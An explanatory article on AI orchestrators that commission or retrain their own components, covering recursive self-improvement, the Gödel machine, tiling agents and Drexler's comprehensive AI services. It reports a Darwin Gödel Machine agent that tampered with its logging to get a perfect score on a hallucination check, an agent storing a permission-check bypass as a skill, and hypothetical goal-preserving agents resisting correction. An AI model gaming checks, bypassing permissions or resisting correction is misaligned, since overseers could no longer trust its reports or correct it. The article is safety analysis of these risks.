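# AI orchestrators that commission, retrain or replace their own component services

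## Services, orchestrators and the development loop

An AI orchestrator is an AI system that divides a task among other AI systems and combines their results. Some of those systems may themselves do AI development, which means training models or writing the instructions and code that surround them. An orchestrator with access to such systems can commission new components, have old ones retrained and use the results. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is ordinary procurement, done fast, or an indirect way for an agent to modify itself, which would raise the old worries about self-modifying machines. The answer depends largely on who makes which decisions.

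### A translation business orders a better legal translator

A hypothetical company sells document translation. Customers upload files and an orchestrator runs the jobs. It sends contracts to one translation system and advertising copy to another, passes the drafts through a terminology checker and assembles the finished document. After some months, its records show that customers dispute the contracts far more often than anything else, mostly because the legal translator muddles indemnity clauses. The orchestrator writes a specification for a better legal translator and sends it, along with a budget and four thousand corrected contracts, to an AI system that builds translation models. That system returns three candidates. The orchestrator tests each of them on contracts that were not in their training data, picks the one with the fewest serious errors and switches the legal work to it.

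Each translator here is a *service*, an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a client, using bounded resources and time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) also used translation as an example of a bounded task, noting that a translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still have nothing to do except translate. Drexler added that building translators is a bounded task too. A service that builds or improves AI systems is a *development service*. A *component* is a service, such as the legal translator, that an orchestrator uses to do part of its work. The *orchestrator* divides the task among components and combines their results; some papers call it a meta-agent, a director or an overseer.

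*Commissioning* means ordering a new, retrained or replacement component from a development service. It requires *commissioning authority*, the power to place the order, spend computing resources on it and put the result into use. The orchestrator in the story has all these powers. Its owners could have divided them, for instance by letting the orchestrator order and test any component but requiring a manager to approve each one before it goes into use. The *evaluator* is whatever scores candidates and so determines which can go into service. In the story, it consists of the unseen contracts and the rule for counting serious errors, and the orchestrator chose both.

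One turn of a development loop consists of finding a weakness, ordering a fix, testing it and installing it. In a *closed loop*, the system sets its own aims and makes, judges and installs changes without a decision from outside. The translation business comes close, because its owners chose the line of business but no person decided anything after that, not even that contracts needed fixing.

### Prompts, harnesses and weights

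The orchestrator had cheaper options than a new model. A working AI agent consists of a model, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, and a *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, divides the harness into tools, context (the text the model receives in a given call), memory, skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) and executable code.

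Changing a prompt is the lightest intervention. Someone might add a line telling the legal translator to keep defined terms identical throughout a contract. Anyone can read that line, and deleting it undoes the change. The prompt is technically part of the harness, but most of the harness isn't instructions to the model. For example, the orchestrator could give the translator a database of bilingual statutes to search, or add code that rejects any draft whose clause numbers don't match the original. That code runs even if the model misreads or ignores its instructions. Retraining goes further and changes the model's weights. Nobody can read the difference between the old and new weights line by line, so checking the change requires testing the model.

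Working systems exist for each kind of change, and Zhou and colleagues describe several. GEPA revises an agent's instructions based on its past runs and tests each revision before keeping it. RRSI edits code, context, memory and skills together while the model stays frozen. SEAL has a model write its own training material, fine-tunes the model on it, and uses the updated model's score as the reward for writing better material.

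Deeper changes are not necessarily riskier. Retraining has side effects that are hard to foresee. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that becomes more skilled but less reliable at refusing requests or protecting privacy. But the paper's clearest example of a lasting fault involves no change to the weights. A coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check, stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again in later work.

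### Composing, commissioning and changing the orchestrator

An orchestrator *composes* when it arranges components that already exist. For example, it might send each contract to two translators and have a third system reconcile the drafts. This gives the business a new capability without anyone building a new model. An orchestrator *commissions* when it has a new component built or an existing one altered. It might also change itself by rewriting its instructions for dividing up jobs, editing its control code, or having its own model retrained.

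In practice these acts overlap. An orchestrator that writes a new prompt for an existing model, gives it two tools and uses the result as a legal specialist has done something between composing and commissioning. It helps to record how long the specialist lasts, which Gong and colleagues call *persistence*. This ranges from changes that disappear at the end of one task to changes that later versions of the system inherit.

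The distinction between commissioning and self-change matters more for who is in control, and it is harder to maintain. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the rules that route each subtask to a model as part of the harness. By that definition, an orchestrator that switches its legal work to a new translator edits its own harness, so every installation changes the orchestrator a little. With a translator the change hardly matters, because one address replaces another and the orchestrator goes on choosing jobs, tests and suppliers exactly as before. If the new component is a planner, which the orchestrator consults about how to split jobs and which weaknesses to fix, the procedure is the same, but the orchestrator's later decisions depend on the component it installs. An orchestrator that commissions and installs its own planner therefore looks a good deal like a *self-modifying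 agent*, a goal-directed system that changes the program or weights that determine its own later behaviour.

Under existing classifications, an update's category depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Zhou and colleagues separate *Self* updates, which the agent under improvement produces, from *Teacher* updates, which a separate role produces from the agent's records. The new legal translator is a Teacher update if the agent is the translator, but a Self update if the agent is the whole translation system, including the orchestrator and suppliers.

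### Five questions to ask of a development loop

Because the boundary is so easy to move, it is safer to compare loops by who makes each decision. These five questions are a working tool for that comparison, not an established standard.

1. Who sets the objective?
2. Who proposes changes?
3. Who judges the candidates?
4. Who authorises installation and spending?
5. Which parts can change, and do they include the orchestrator and the evaluator?

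The nearest published relative is the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, who write one round of self-improvement as

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

where Aₜ is the system at round t, both model and harness. P generates a candidate from it, F returns the candidate together with feedback on it, and R compares that with the current system and settles what survives into the next round. Nine settings then describe a method, among them which resource changes, who forms the change, where the feedback comes from and what the criterion for acceptance is. P corresponds to the question about proposals and F to the question about judging, while R covers part of the question about authorisation. The objective appears nowhere as a setting of its own.

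That gap is common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the system improves and how far people remain involved. It states that both axes take the objective as given. For an orchestrator, the objective cannot be left out. A translator that renders awkward clauses too vaguely for anyone to object would do very well if the translation business aimed to reduce disputes, but would be ruled out if the aim were faithful translation.

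In the translation case, proposals already come from two sources. The orchestrator chose which weakness to address and wrote the specification, but the development service chose how to train the candidates. An owner who reads only the specification therefore misses the training decisions that also shaped the new component.

Chen and colleagues emphasise judging most. They use *verifier* for an evaluator with guarantees of soundness, such as a checker of formal proofs, and *judge* for one based on a trained or prompted model. They rank signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. Legal translation fits this scale poorly, because no proof checker can confirm that an indemnity clause is well translated. Gong and colleagues distinguish two ways judging can go wrong.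 A fixed evaluator can be biased and favour the wrong candidates in every round. The evaluator itself can also shift, and if its revisions draw on outputs it approved earlier, its blind spots get worse.

Authorising a change is different from judging it, although automated loops tend to combine the two. Gong and colleagues' formal description separates generating candidates, selecting one and committing it to the system, which leaves room for someone to reject the selected candidate. Chen and colleagues describe three arrangements: a person reviews each change ("human-in-the-loop"), an automatic signal scores changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment ("human-on-the-loop"), or the system applies its own changes with no human review. Neither their axes nor the nine settings of Zhou and colleagues include spending, but it matters to authorisation because a larger budget lets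 the orchestrator test more candidates. A test set that fairly judges three candidates becomes unreliable with three thousand, because some candidate will score well by luck and the orchestrator will install it.

Gong and colleagues use the term *mutable scope* for the parts of a system that can change, which can extend from its outputs through its memory and weights to its evaluators and update procedures. Yampolskiy (2015) raised the issue before current systems existed, asking in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* whether a self-improving program must be free to alter all of its code or whether some parts, such as its goals and verification module, must stay fixed across generations. Chen and colleagues make this their central division, separating bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from the open-ended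 kind, which also changes the criteria for improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey are on the bounded side, with people still auditing the results. Closed loops of any kind are rare in these papers, and the kind they consider most consequential is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better". These findings describe only the published literature, and Chen and colleagues concede that work inside the leading AI companies is visible only as far as the companies publish it.

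### Good's machine and the word "self"

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines goes back at least to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would need to invent nothing further. Many retellings leave out his condition, quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

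Good's step from "could design better machines" to an intelligence explosion needs more support than he gave it, because each round of improvement has to leave enough room for the next. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that speeds up other programs, when run on its own source code, may gain perhaps 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing.

Good's argument requires only that one machine design another, which is closer to commissioning than to self-modification. The later term *recursive self-improvement* introduced the "self". It refers to an AI system that improves itself or builds its successor, with each version better able to make the next. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. Companies still use the term differently. The AI company Anthropic, in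 *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Other companies, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), apply the term to any feedback from AI into improving models.

For Yampolskiy, self-improvement is recursive only if the system gets better at improving itself, so engineering a faster kind of memory counts but buying more memory does not. By that measure the translation business has improved without recursion, because a better legal translator does not help build the next one, though a better planner might. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction by Duan and colleagues between two kinds of recursion. Recursion is *structural* once an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and *effective* only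 if that change yields better successors on a comparable budget, under independent assessment. Installing the planner makes the recursion structural, but only a test can establish whether it is effective.

AI development tools can also improve AI development tools without any single system improving itself, which Drexler calls *recursive technology improvement*. Yampolskiy noted that if a program replaces most of its source code several times, it is unclear what the "self" refers to, and he suggested reading the abbreviation RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the problem. He classed improvement through several AI systems working together as *indirect*, a category that fits arrangements like the orchestrator's. In direct improvement, one system makes all the modifications to itself.

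## Programs that rewrite themselves: the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An orchestrator that installs its own planner resembles self-modifying agents such as the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its code only after proving that the change is worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built and ran in 2025, tests changes to its code after making them.

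### The Gödel machine

Most learning programs improve at a task, but their learning algorithm stays as its programmers wrote it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the learning algorithm. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formulas can refer to themselves.

The machine's initial program has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a *proof searcher*, which looks for improvements to the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. It works from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what resources each action uses, what the designers know about the environment (possibly only as probabilities) and the full text of the initial program. The program can contain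 its own description by the same technique that lets programs print their own source code.

The axioms also include a *utility function*, which defines the machine's goal. Schmidhuber's standard example is

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward it receives at time t, T is the end of its life and E means the expected value. In words, utility is all the reward the machine can expect from now on. Designers can substitute any other goal that they can write as a formula, such as the best result in the worst case.

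The searcher runs through short programs that generate proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule of inference, so no invalid step can get in. They also write candidate replacements for the machine's current program. The machine switches to a candidate only when it has proved a statement of this form:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep running the current program at time t₁)

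It then checks that t₁ has not passed and hands control to the new program, which can overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher.

Some proofs of this kind could be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to prove that the time saved over a long lifetime outweighs the time spent making the change, which it can do without calculating either utility.

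### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Keeping the current program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality already counts every better rewrite the machine might later find. If waiting had higher utility, the machine could not prove that switching now is better. This is the whole proof of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which is that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem also covers changes to how the machine rewrites itself. A new program's utility depends on everything it later does, including further rewrites, so a single proof accounts for them all.

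Schmidhuber calls these rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only relative to a particular utility function, set of axioms and initial searcher. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so some real improvements stay out of reach even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt unproved changes because they worked when tried.

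Proof search is also slow. Schmidhuber shows that if a method can find the needed proof in f steps, the searcher will find it in roughly f/P steps, where P is the probability that the searcher assigned to that method in advance. He treats 1/P as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. If the method is a string of 100 instructions from a set of ten, all equally likely, then 1/P is 10¹⁰⁰. The machine could reduce this by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite helps.

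With current AI systems, the problem arises even earlier. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works with another, depending on how the agent's model was trained, even though adding the tool seems bound to help. Axioms could list every weight in the model, but nobody knows how to derive from them whether the tool will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to implement Schmidhuber's idea until agents based on large language models arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the best-known of these systems, drops the requirement of proof.

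### Why an agent would keep its goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite even its utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. This condition usually protects the goal. Suppose an agent that values only faithful translation considers a rewrite that would make it value only speed. The rewritten agent would translate faster but less faithfully, which is worse by the agent's current goal, so the agent rejects the rewrite. It judges rewrites by its current goal, as it does any other action, so it needs no special attachment to that goal to preserve it.

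However, an agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by replacing it. If a publisher offered the translation agent far more work on condition that it adopt a slightly different goal, accepting might lead to more faithful translation overall.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines these ideas more generally. One agent *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat like tiles on a floor. Safety researchers want good properties to tile because a safeguard is of little use if the system would rather remove it.

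Goal preservation can be unwelcome, though, because an agent with a badly chosen goal has the same reason to keep it and may resist when its owners try to correct the mistake. Demski and colleagues therefore also want AI systems to trust people, so that a system doesn't interfere when someone tries to modify it or shut it down.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that wants its successor to share its goal must also be confident that the successor will reason well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, and found that the simplest formal version has a problem with self-trust.

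Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build B, which runs on faster hardware but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. A cannot check all of B's future actions one by one, because the point of building B is that it will work out things A has not. So A needs a general argument:

1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
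2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore B's actions will be safe.

A can establish the first step by reading B's code, but the second is a problem because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that whenever T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", T also proves X itself. If A could prove the second step for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1". T would then prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, A cannot approve B by this argument, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

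A could approve a successor that reasons less powerfully. For example, A's axioms might include the statement that everything provable from some weaker set T₀ is true. A can then approve a successor that uses T₀. But that successor faces the same obstacle and can approve only a successor with still weaker axioms. Each generation loses some reasoning power, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

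Schmidhuber's theorem applies only to rewrites for which the machine has found a proof. The Löbian obstacle makes it doubtful that a suitable proof exists when the new program will itself act on proofs, so the theorem does not remove this difficulty.

The obstacle may be specific to agents that require certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its entire policy (its response to every possible observation) in a single calculation. If rewards depend only on what an agent does and not on how it thinks, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

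But an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later version of itself to work anything out. To let the agent choose its responses one at a time, Demski and colleagues also have to assume, roughly, that its separate choices already fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and consider the theory a long way from practical advice. No theorem yet explains why a realistic agent should trust a more capable successor.

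### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds the successor and measures its performance instead of requiring a proof. It improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a Python repository containing the agent's prompts, tools and workflow. The agents edit their own repository, which serves as the model's harness, but not the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues began with one deliberately simple agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round of the loop has four steps.

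1. *Choose a parent.* The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and picks one at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants.
2. *Diagnose a weakness.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. *Edit.* The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

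The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solved half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solved only a fifth but has no children gets 0.047, almost the same. This keeps the search from piling onto the current leader. It paid off in one run, where the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through agents that scored worse than their parents.

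People set the objective by choosing the benchmark used to score the agents. The agents cannot change the model, the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, or the separate diagnosis step. Zhang and colleagues imagine later versions that rewrite their own training scripts to update the model too, but did not attempt this.

### How much came from self-modification

The main tests used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made many of the same changes. The agents gained a tool that replaces a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and they began to make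 several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the design changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
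| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to self-modification because the original agent does all the editing, so the editor never improves. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so self-modification accounts for at most 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain. Even that comparison is uneven, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-editor run about $10,000. The system has not yet met Duan and colleagues' test for effective recursion, which requires better successors on a comparable budget.

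The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. It was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. Breaking successors less often is an improvement in one fairly basic part of self-modification.

The improvements carried over to other models, but unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, while the starting agent with the same model scored 19.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run had used OpenAI's o3-mini, and switching it to either Claude model left it only about one point ahead of the starting agent. Some of its gains probably came from workarounds for o3-mini's weaknesses.

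### A perfect score without a fix

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from making up the results of tools it had not used. They scored each agent by checking its logs for signs of invented tool use. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had changed its logging so that the check no longer worked, and the fault remained. Another agent made real progress on the fault but scored 1.67 out of 2.

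The agents could not see or edit the checking code, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden because this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the agents still produced the records that the code checked, and a secure evaluator needs evidence that the system under test cannot rewrite.

### Making the editor editable

Several later systems build on the same idea, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants counts as valuable. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem.

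The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This makes sense because editing an agent is a coding task, but the assumption fails for other skills. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the original researchers, therefore puts two agents into one editable program. A *task agent* does the work, and a *meta agent* modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent also decides what to change, which removes the fixed diagnosis step.

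On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the original, but it did better in other fields. In one test, it had to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected particular papers, and its accuracy rose from 0 to 71%. That overstates the gain, because the first agent scored zero only for putting its answers in the wrong format, and accepting nearly every paper would have been right about half the time. Still, the system did better than an existing reviewer designed by people, which scored 63%. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero. When the researchers rewrote its diagnosis step by hand for the new field, it reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71% statistically. The editable version therefore roughly matched the fixed one customised by hand, without needing people to customise it.

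Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had learned anything general about making improvements. They froze meta agents from runs on paper review and robot training and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics, a field they had not encountered. Within 50 iterations, the best graders typically reached 63% accuracy. The original meta agent typically produced nothing that scored above zero in the same number of attempts. Moving only the meta agent to the new field worked almost as well as moving the whole program (62%), while moving only the task agent achieved little (10%). The benefit came from the meta agent, which had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked.

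This is better evidence of recursive improvement than the 2025 results, because it measures the ability to improve other agents separately from the ability to do a task. But earlier experience seems to speed up the meta agents' progress more than it raises their final score. When they could keep changing for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

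The researchers prevented the system from changing the evaluator, the task data, the model or the number of iterations, partly for safety and partly to stop it from gaming the scores. In most experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. When they let the system edit that rule, starting from random choice, the average score across paper review and robot training was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice throughout and 0.53 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. In every run the system reinvented a standard formula for balancing promising options against untried ones, then added complications that did not reliably help.

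## Drexler's comprehensive AI services: improvement without a self-improving agent

The Gödel machine and its successors improve by rewriting their own code. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who earlier popularised nanotechnology, thinks AI can improve AI without any system rewriting itself. He developed the argument at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he was a colleague of Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had explored the dangers of a self-improving agent.

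Drexler's alternative is *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of services that can together perform any task, including building new services. The collection would have the abilities people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), but no single service would need them all, and none would need to improve itself.

### Automating AI development one task at a time

Drexler's argument assumes that AI will become able to take over human tasks of every kind. The parts of AI development that machines can't yet do are human tasks, so AI will take over those too, piece by piece. Drexler assumes nothing about which pieces go first or how fast.

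The tasks are varied and only loosely connected. They include inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, designing chips, consulting customers and testing products. None of them requires a system that is good at everything. By 2019, automated searches had already found better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of options to search. In a 2018 talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings for a training run, a laborious job, would require human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed how to outperform people at it.

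The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on the opening assumption, and anyone who doubts that assumption can equally doubt the conclusion. Drexler sees no obvious limit to AI progress per unit of human effort or to the pace of AI development. His argument supports the claim about effort better than the claim about pace. If machines take over a share p of the human work behind each advance, the same amount of human work produces 1/(1 − p) times as many advances. That is twice as many when machines do half the work, ten times as many at 90% and a hundred times as many at 99%. But advances also take computing power and time. A laboratory whose staff have almost nothing left to do may still wait months for a large training run, so progress per year can grow much more slowly than progress per hour of human work.

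### A loop with no self in it

Suppose a search service finds a better network design. Another service uses the design to train a better programming system, which then writes a faster search tool. Each product helps to make the next, but no system in the chain has altered itself, so this is recursive technology improvement rather than recursive self-improvement. The gains go into shared building blocks, such as algorithms and training methods, and from there into the next generation of development services.

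Drexler writes that the process has "no locus of activity" that corresponds to self-improvement. He compares it to today's AI research community, in which loosely connected groups improve every part of the technology, including the tools they all use.

The services that build other services also build one another, and Drexler calls the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". Ordinary software development already works this way. Programmers routinely use one version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, to build the next.

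Drexler also describes what could happen when no existing service fits a task, which is when an orchestrator would want to commission one. He pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering the tasks it can do. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a nearby service may be close enough to adapt by fine-tuning. Otherwise, a more general learning system can train a new service on demand. Behind that system, a further layer of development services searches through designs, training algorithms and data sets. The deeper layers cover more tasks but need more data and computing power on first use. The translation orchestrator took much the same route when it sent out its specification. Drexler does not discuss here who decides to spend these resources, though that decision is a large part of commissioning authority.

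That omission matters for the claim about a locus. The research community has no locus because nobody is in charge of it, but the translation business has an orchestrator that decides which weakness to fix, what to order and which candidate to install. Drexler argued that centralising development would not change the nature of the tasks. He may well be right, but centralisation does change who chooses among them.

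### Separating the developer from the product

Developing a capability in software means building a system that has it, and the builder can stay the same. If the translation business needs Portuguese, a development service can produce a Portuguese translator without changing itself or the orchestrator. It's natural to assume that a machine must change itself to acquire a skill, because people do.

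Drexler supports this by distinguishing learning from competence. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning anything more.

Both the services model and the self-improving agent need someone or something to design, test and upgrade new capabilities. The agent is both the developer and the product, whereas the developer in the services model hands over a separate product that other people or systems can inspect before anyone uses it. Drexler thinks the single agent only looks simpler, because its development process still has all the same parts, hidden inside one system.

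Separation also has commercial advantages, which Drexler illustrates with self-driving cars. A manufacturer can pool records from the whole fleet, train new software centrally, test it and send it to every car. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need on its own, and the training cost per car is 1/N of the total. If developers promptly fix the cause of every new error, the chance that a particular car will encounter a given error is at most about 1/N, or one in 100,000 for a fleet of 100,000.

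This is a good reason to develop centrally and ship fixed versions, but it applies less well to some recent agents. A coding agent that saves reusable skills as it works is learning during use, even if its weights never change. Drexler acknowledged that one system can combine learning and action, but argued that it doesn't have to.

A separate product also gives its owners more control. They can limit its training data, size and memory, and decide whether it can change after release. They can test it on its own and reuse it elsewhere once it has proved reliable. Drexler gives the example of a model that predicts what people would approve of. Such a model is easier to test on its own than inside an agent with its own goals, because the agent may have a reason to deceive the testers.

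Owners can also order from competing suppliers, ask one system to criticise another's proposal and have a third try to break the finished product, as engineers already do. Some theorists expect highly capable self-improving agents to converge on the same knowledge and ways of making decisions, in which case a second agent would add little as a check on the first. Drexler thinks services can stay different enough to check each other, partly because a fixed system cannot negotiate with another system or adapt to that system's purposes.

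The translation business used little of this protection. All three candidates came from one supplier, and the orchestrator that ordered them also chose the test. Rival suppliers and an outside tester would help only if they were independent. Three suppliers that build on the same language model may all mistranslate the same indemnity clause, and a tester built on that model may miss the mistake. Separate testing also doesn't rule out cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that got a perfect score by disabling the logging that a check relied on. Selection for high scores can produce such a result even if no system has a plan to deceive anyone.

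### When new code automatically replaces the old

In Section 3.5 of his report, Drexler considers a process that extends a system's capabilities by producing new code. He grants that "self modification" may be a natural name for this if the new code automatically replaces the previous version and it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system.

Anyone with access to the controls can check the first condition, because it concerns how installation works. An orchestrator with full commissioning authority meets it, since it can put new components into service without asking anyone. Whether the orchestrator meets the second condition depends on where we choose to draw a boundary, so that question is as open as whether the new legal translator was a Self or a Teacher update.

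A better test than convenience for where to draw the boundary comes from an objection Drexler raises elsewhere to treating a group of agents as one. Someone dealing with a group can talk to one member or to its competitor, and treating the group as a single entity assumes they have no such choice. The parts are still usefully separate if the owners of the translation business can go around the orchestrator to question the supplier, get a rival quote and see the rejected candidates. But if everything the owners learn comes through the orchestrator, they are in practice dealing with one system that changes itself, even if many companies supply its parts.

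Drexler doesn't treat self-modification as the normal case because he expects better results from pooling data across many copies of a system, developing upgrades centrally, and testing them before deployment. That is sound engineering, but it doesn't exclude self-modification. For example, a thousand copies of an orchestrator could send their records to a central development service and order an upgrade. The service could build a new orchestrator and test it for a month, and the new version could then automatically replace all thousand copies. Every step follows Drexler's preferred method, but it would be odd to call the process external when the orchestrators supply the data, order the upgrade and receive it.

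The Darwin Gödel Machine blurs the distinction between a self-improving agent and a service that develops other services. Researchers describe its agents as self-modifying, but no agent overwrites itself. A parent's edits produce a new agent, and the parent stays in the archive. One could equally describe the parent as a development service that delivers a product. The process is self-modification in an important sense only because the new agent then takes over the editing.

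The separation between developer and product therefore depends on permissions as well as architecture. If a manager has to approve every installation, replacement is no longer automatic and Drexler's first condition is not met, even if the orchestrator does everything else. But if the manager accepts every recommendation without reading it, replacement is effectively automatic again.

### How services could turn into agents

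Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and none between agents and non-agents. He didn't claim that a system of services would be safe by default, and he was particularly concerned that tightly coupled development components might produce dangerous, unintended agent-like behaviour.

Coupling the components could cause trouble in the translation business even if each had a modest job. Suppose a planner proposes improvements, a builder carries them out, a tester scores the results, and the business regularly retrains all three on each other's output. Retraining keeps planners whose proposals score well and testers whose scores help sustain orders. After many rounds, the three might reliably protect their own budget, although no one gave any of them that goal. Drexler points to a precedent in biology, where evolution produced powerful agents,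 including people, from much simpler ancestors.

Without a clear line between agents and non-agents, it is harder to know when to worry. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans in some way, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. By that standard, a self-driving car and the translation orchestrator are both agents. This doesn't alarm him in itself, because he thinks many useful services are agents with bounded tasks.

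Much of the argument therefore depends on tasks being bounded. An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to gain resources, protect itself and become more capable, which help with almost any long-term aim. Drexler argues that a system with a limited task, budget and deadline has no such reasons, however intelligent it is, because time spent on them would only make it worse at the task. Translating one contract and building one translator are clearly bounded tasks, but keeping a translation business competitive is not. An orchestrator with that assignment can place bounded orders for years, and a larger budget or a better planner would help with all of them. Drexler's argument about the individual services does not automatically apply to the system that keeps ordering them.

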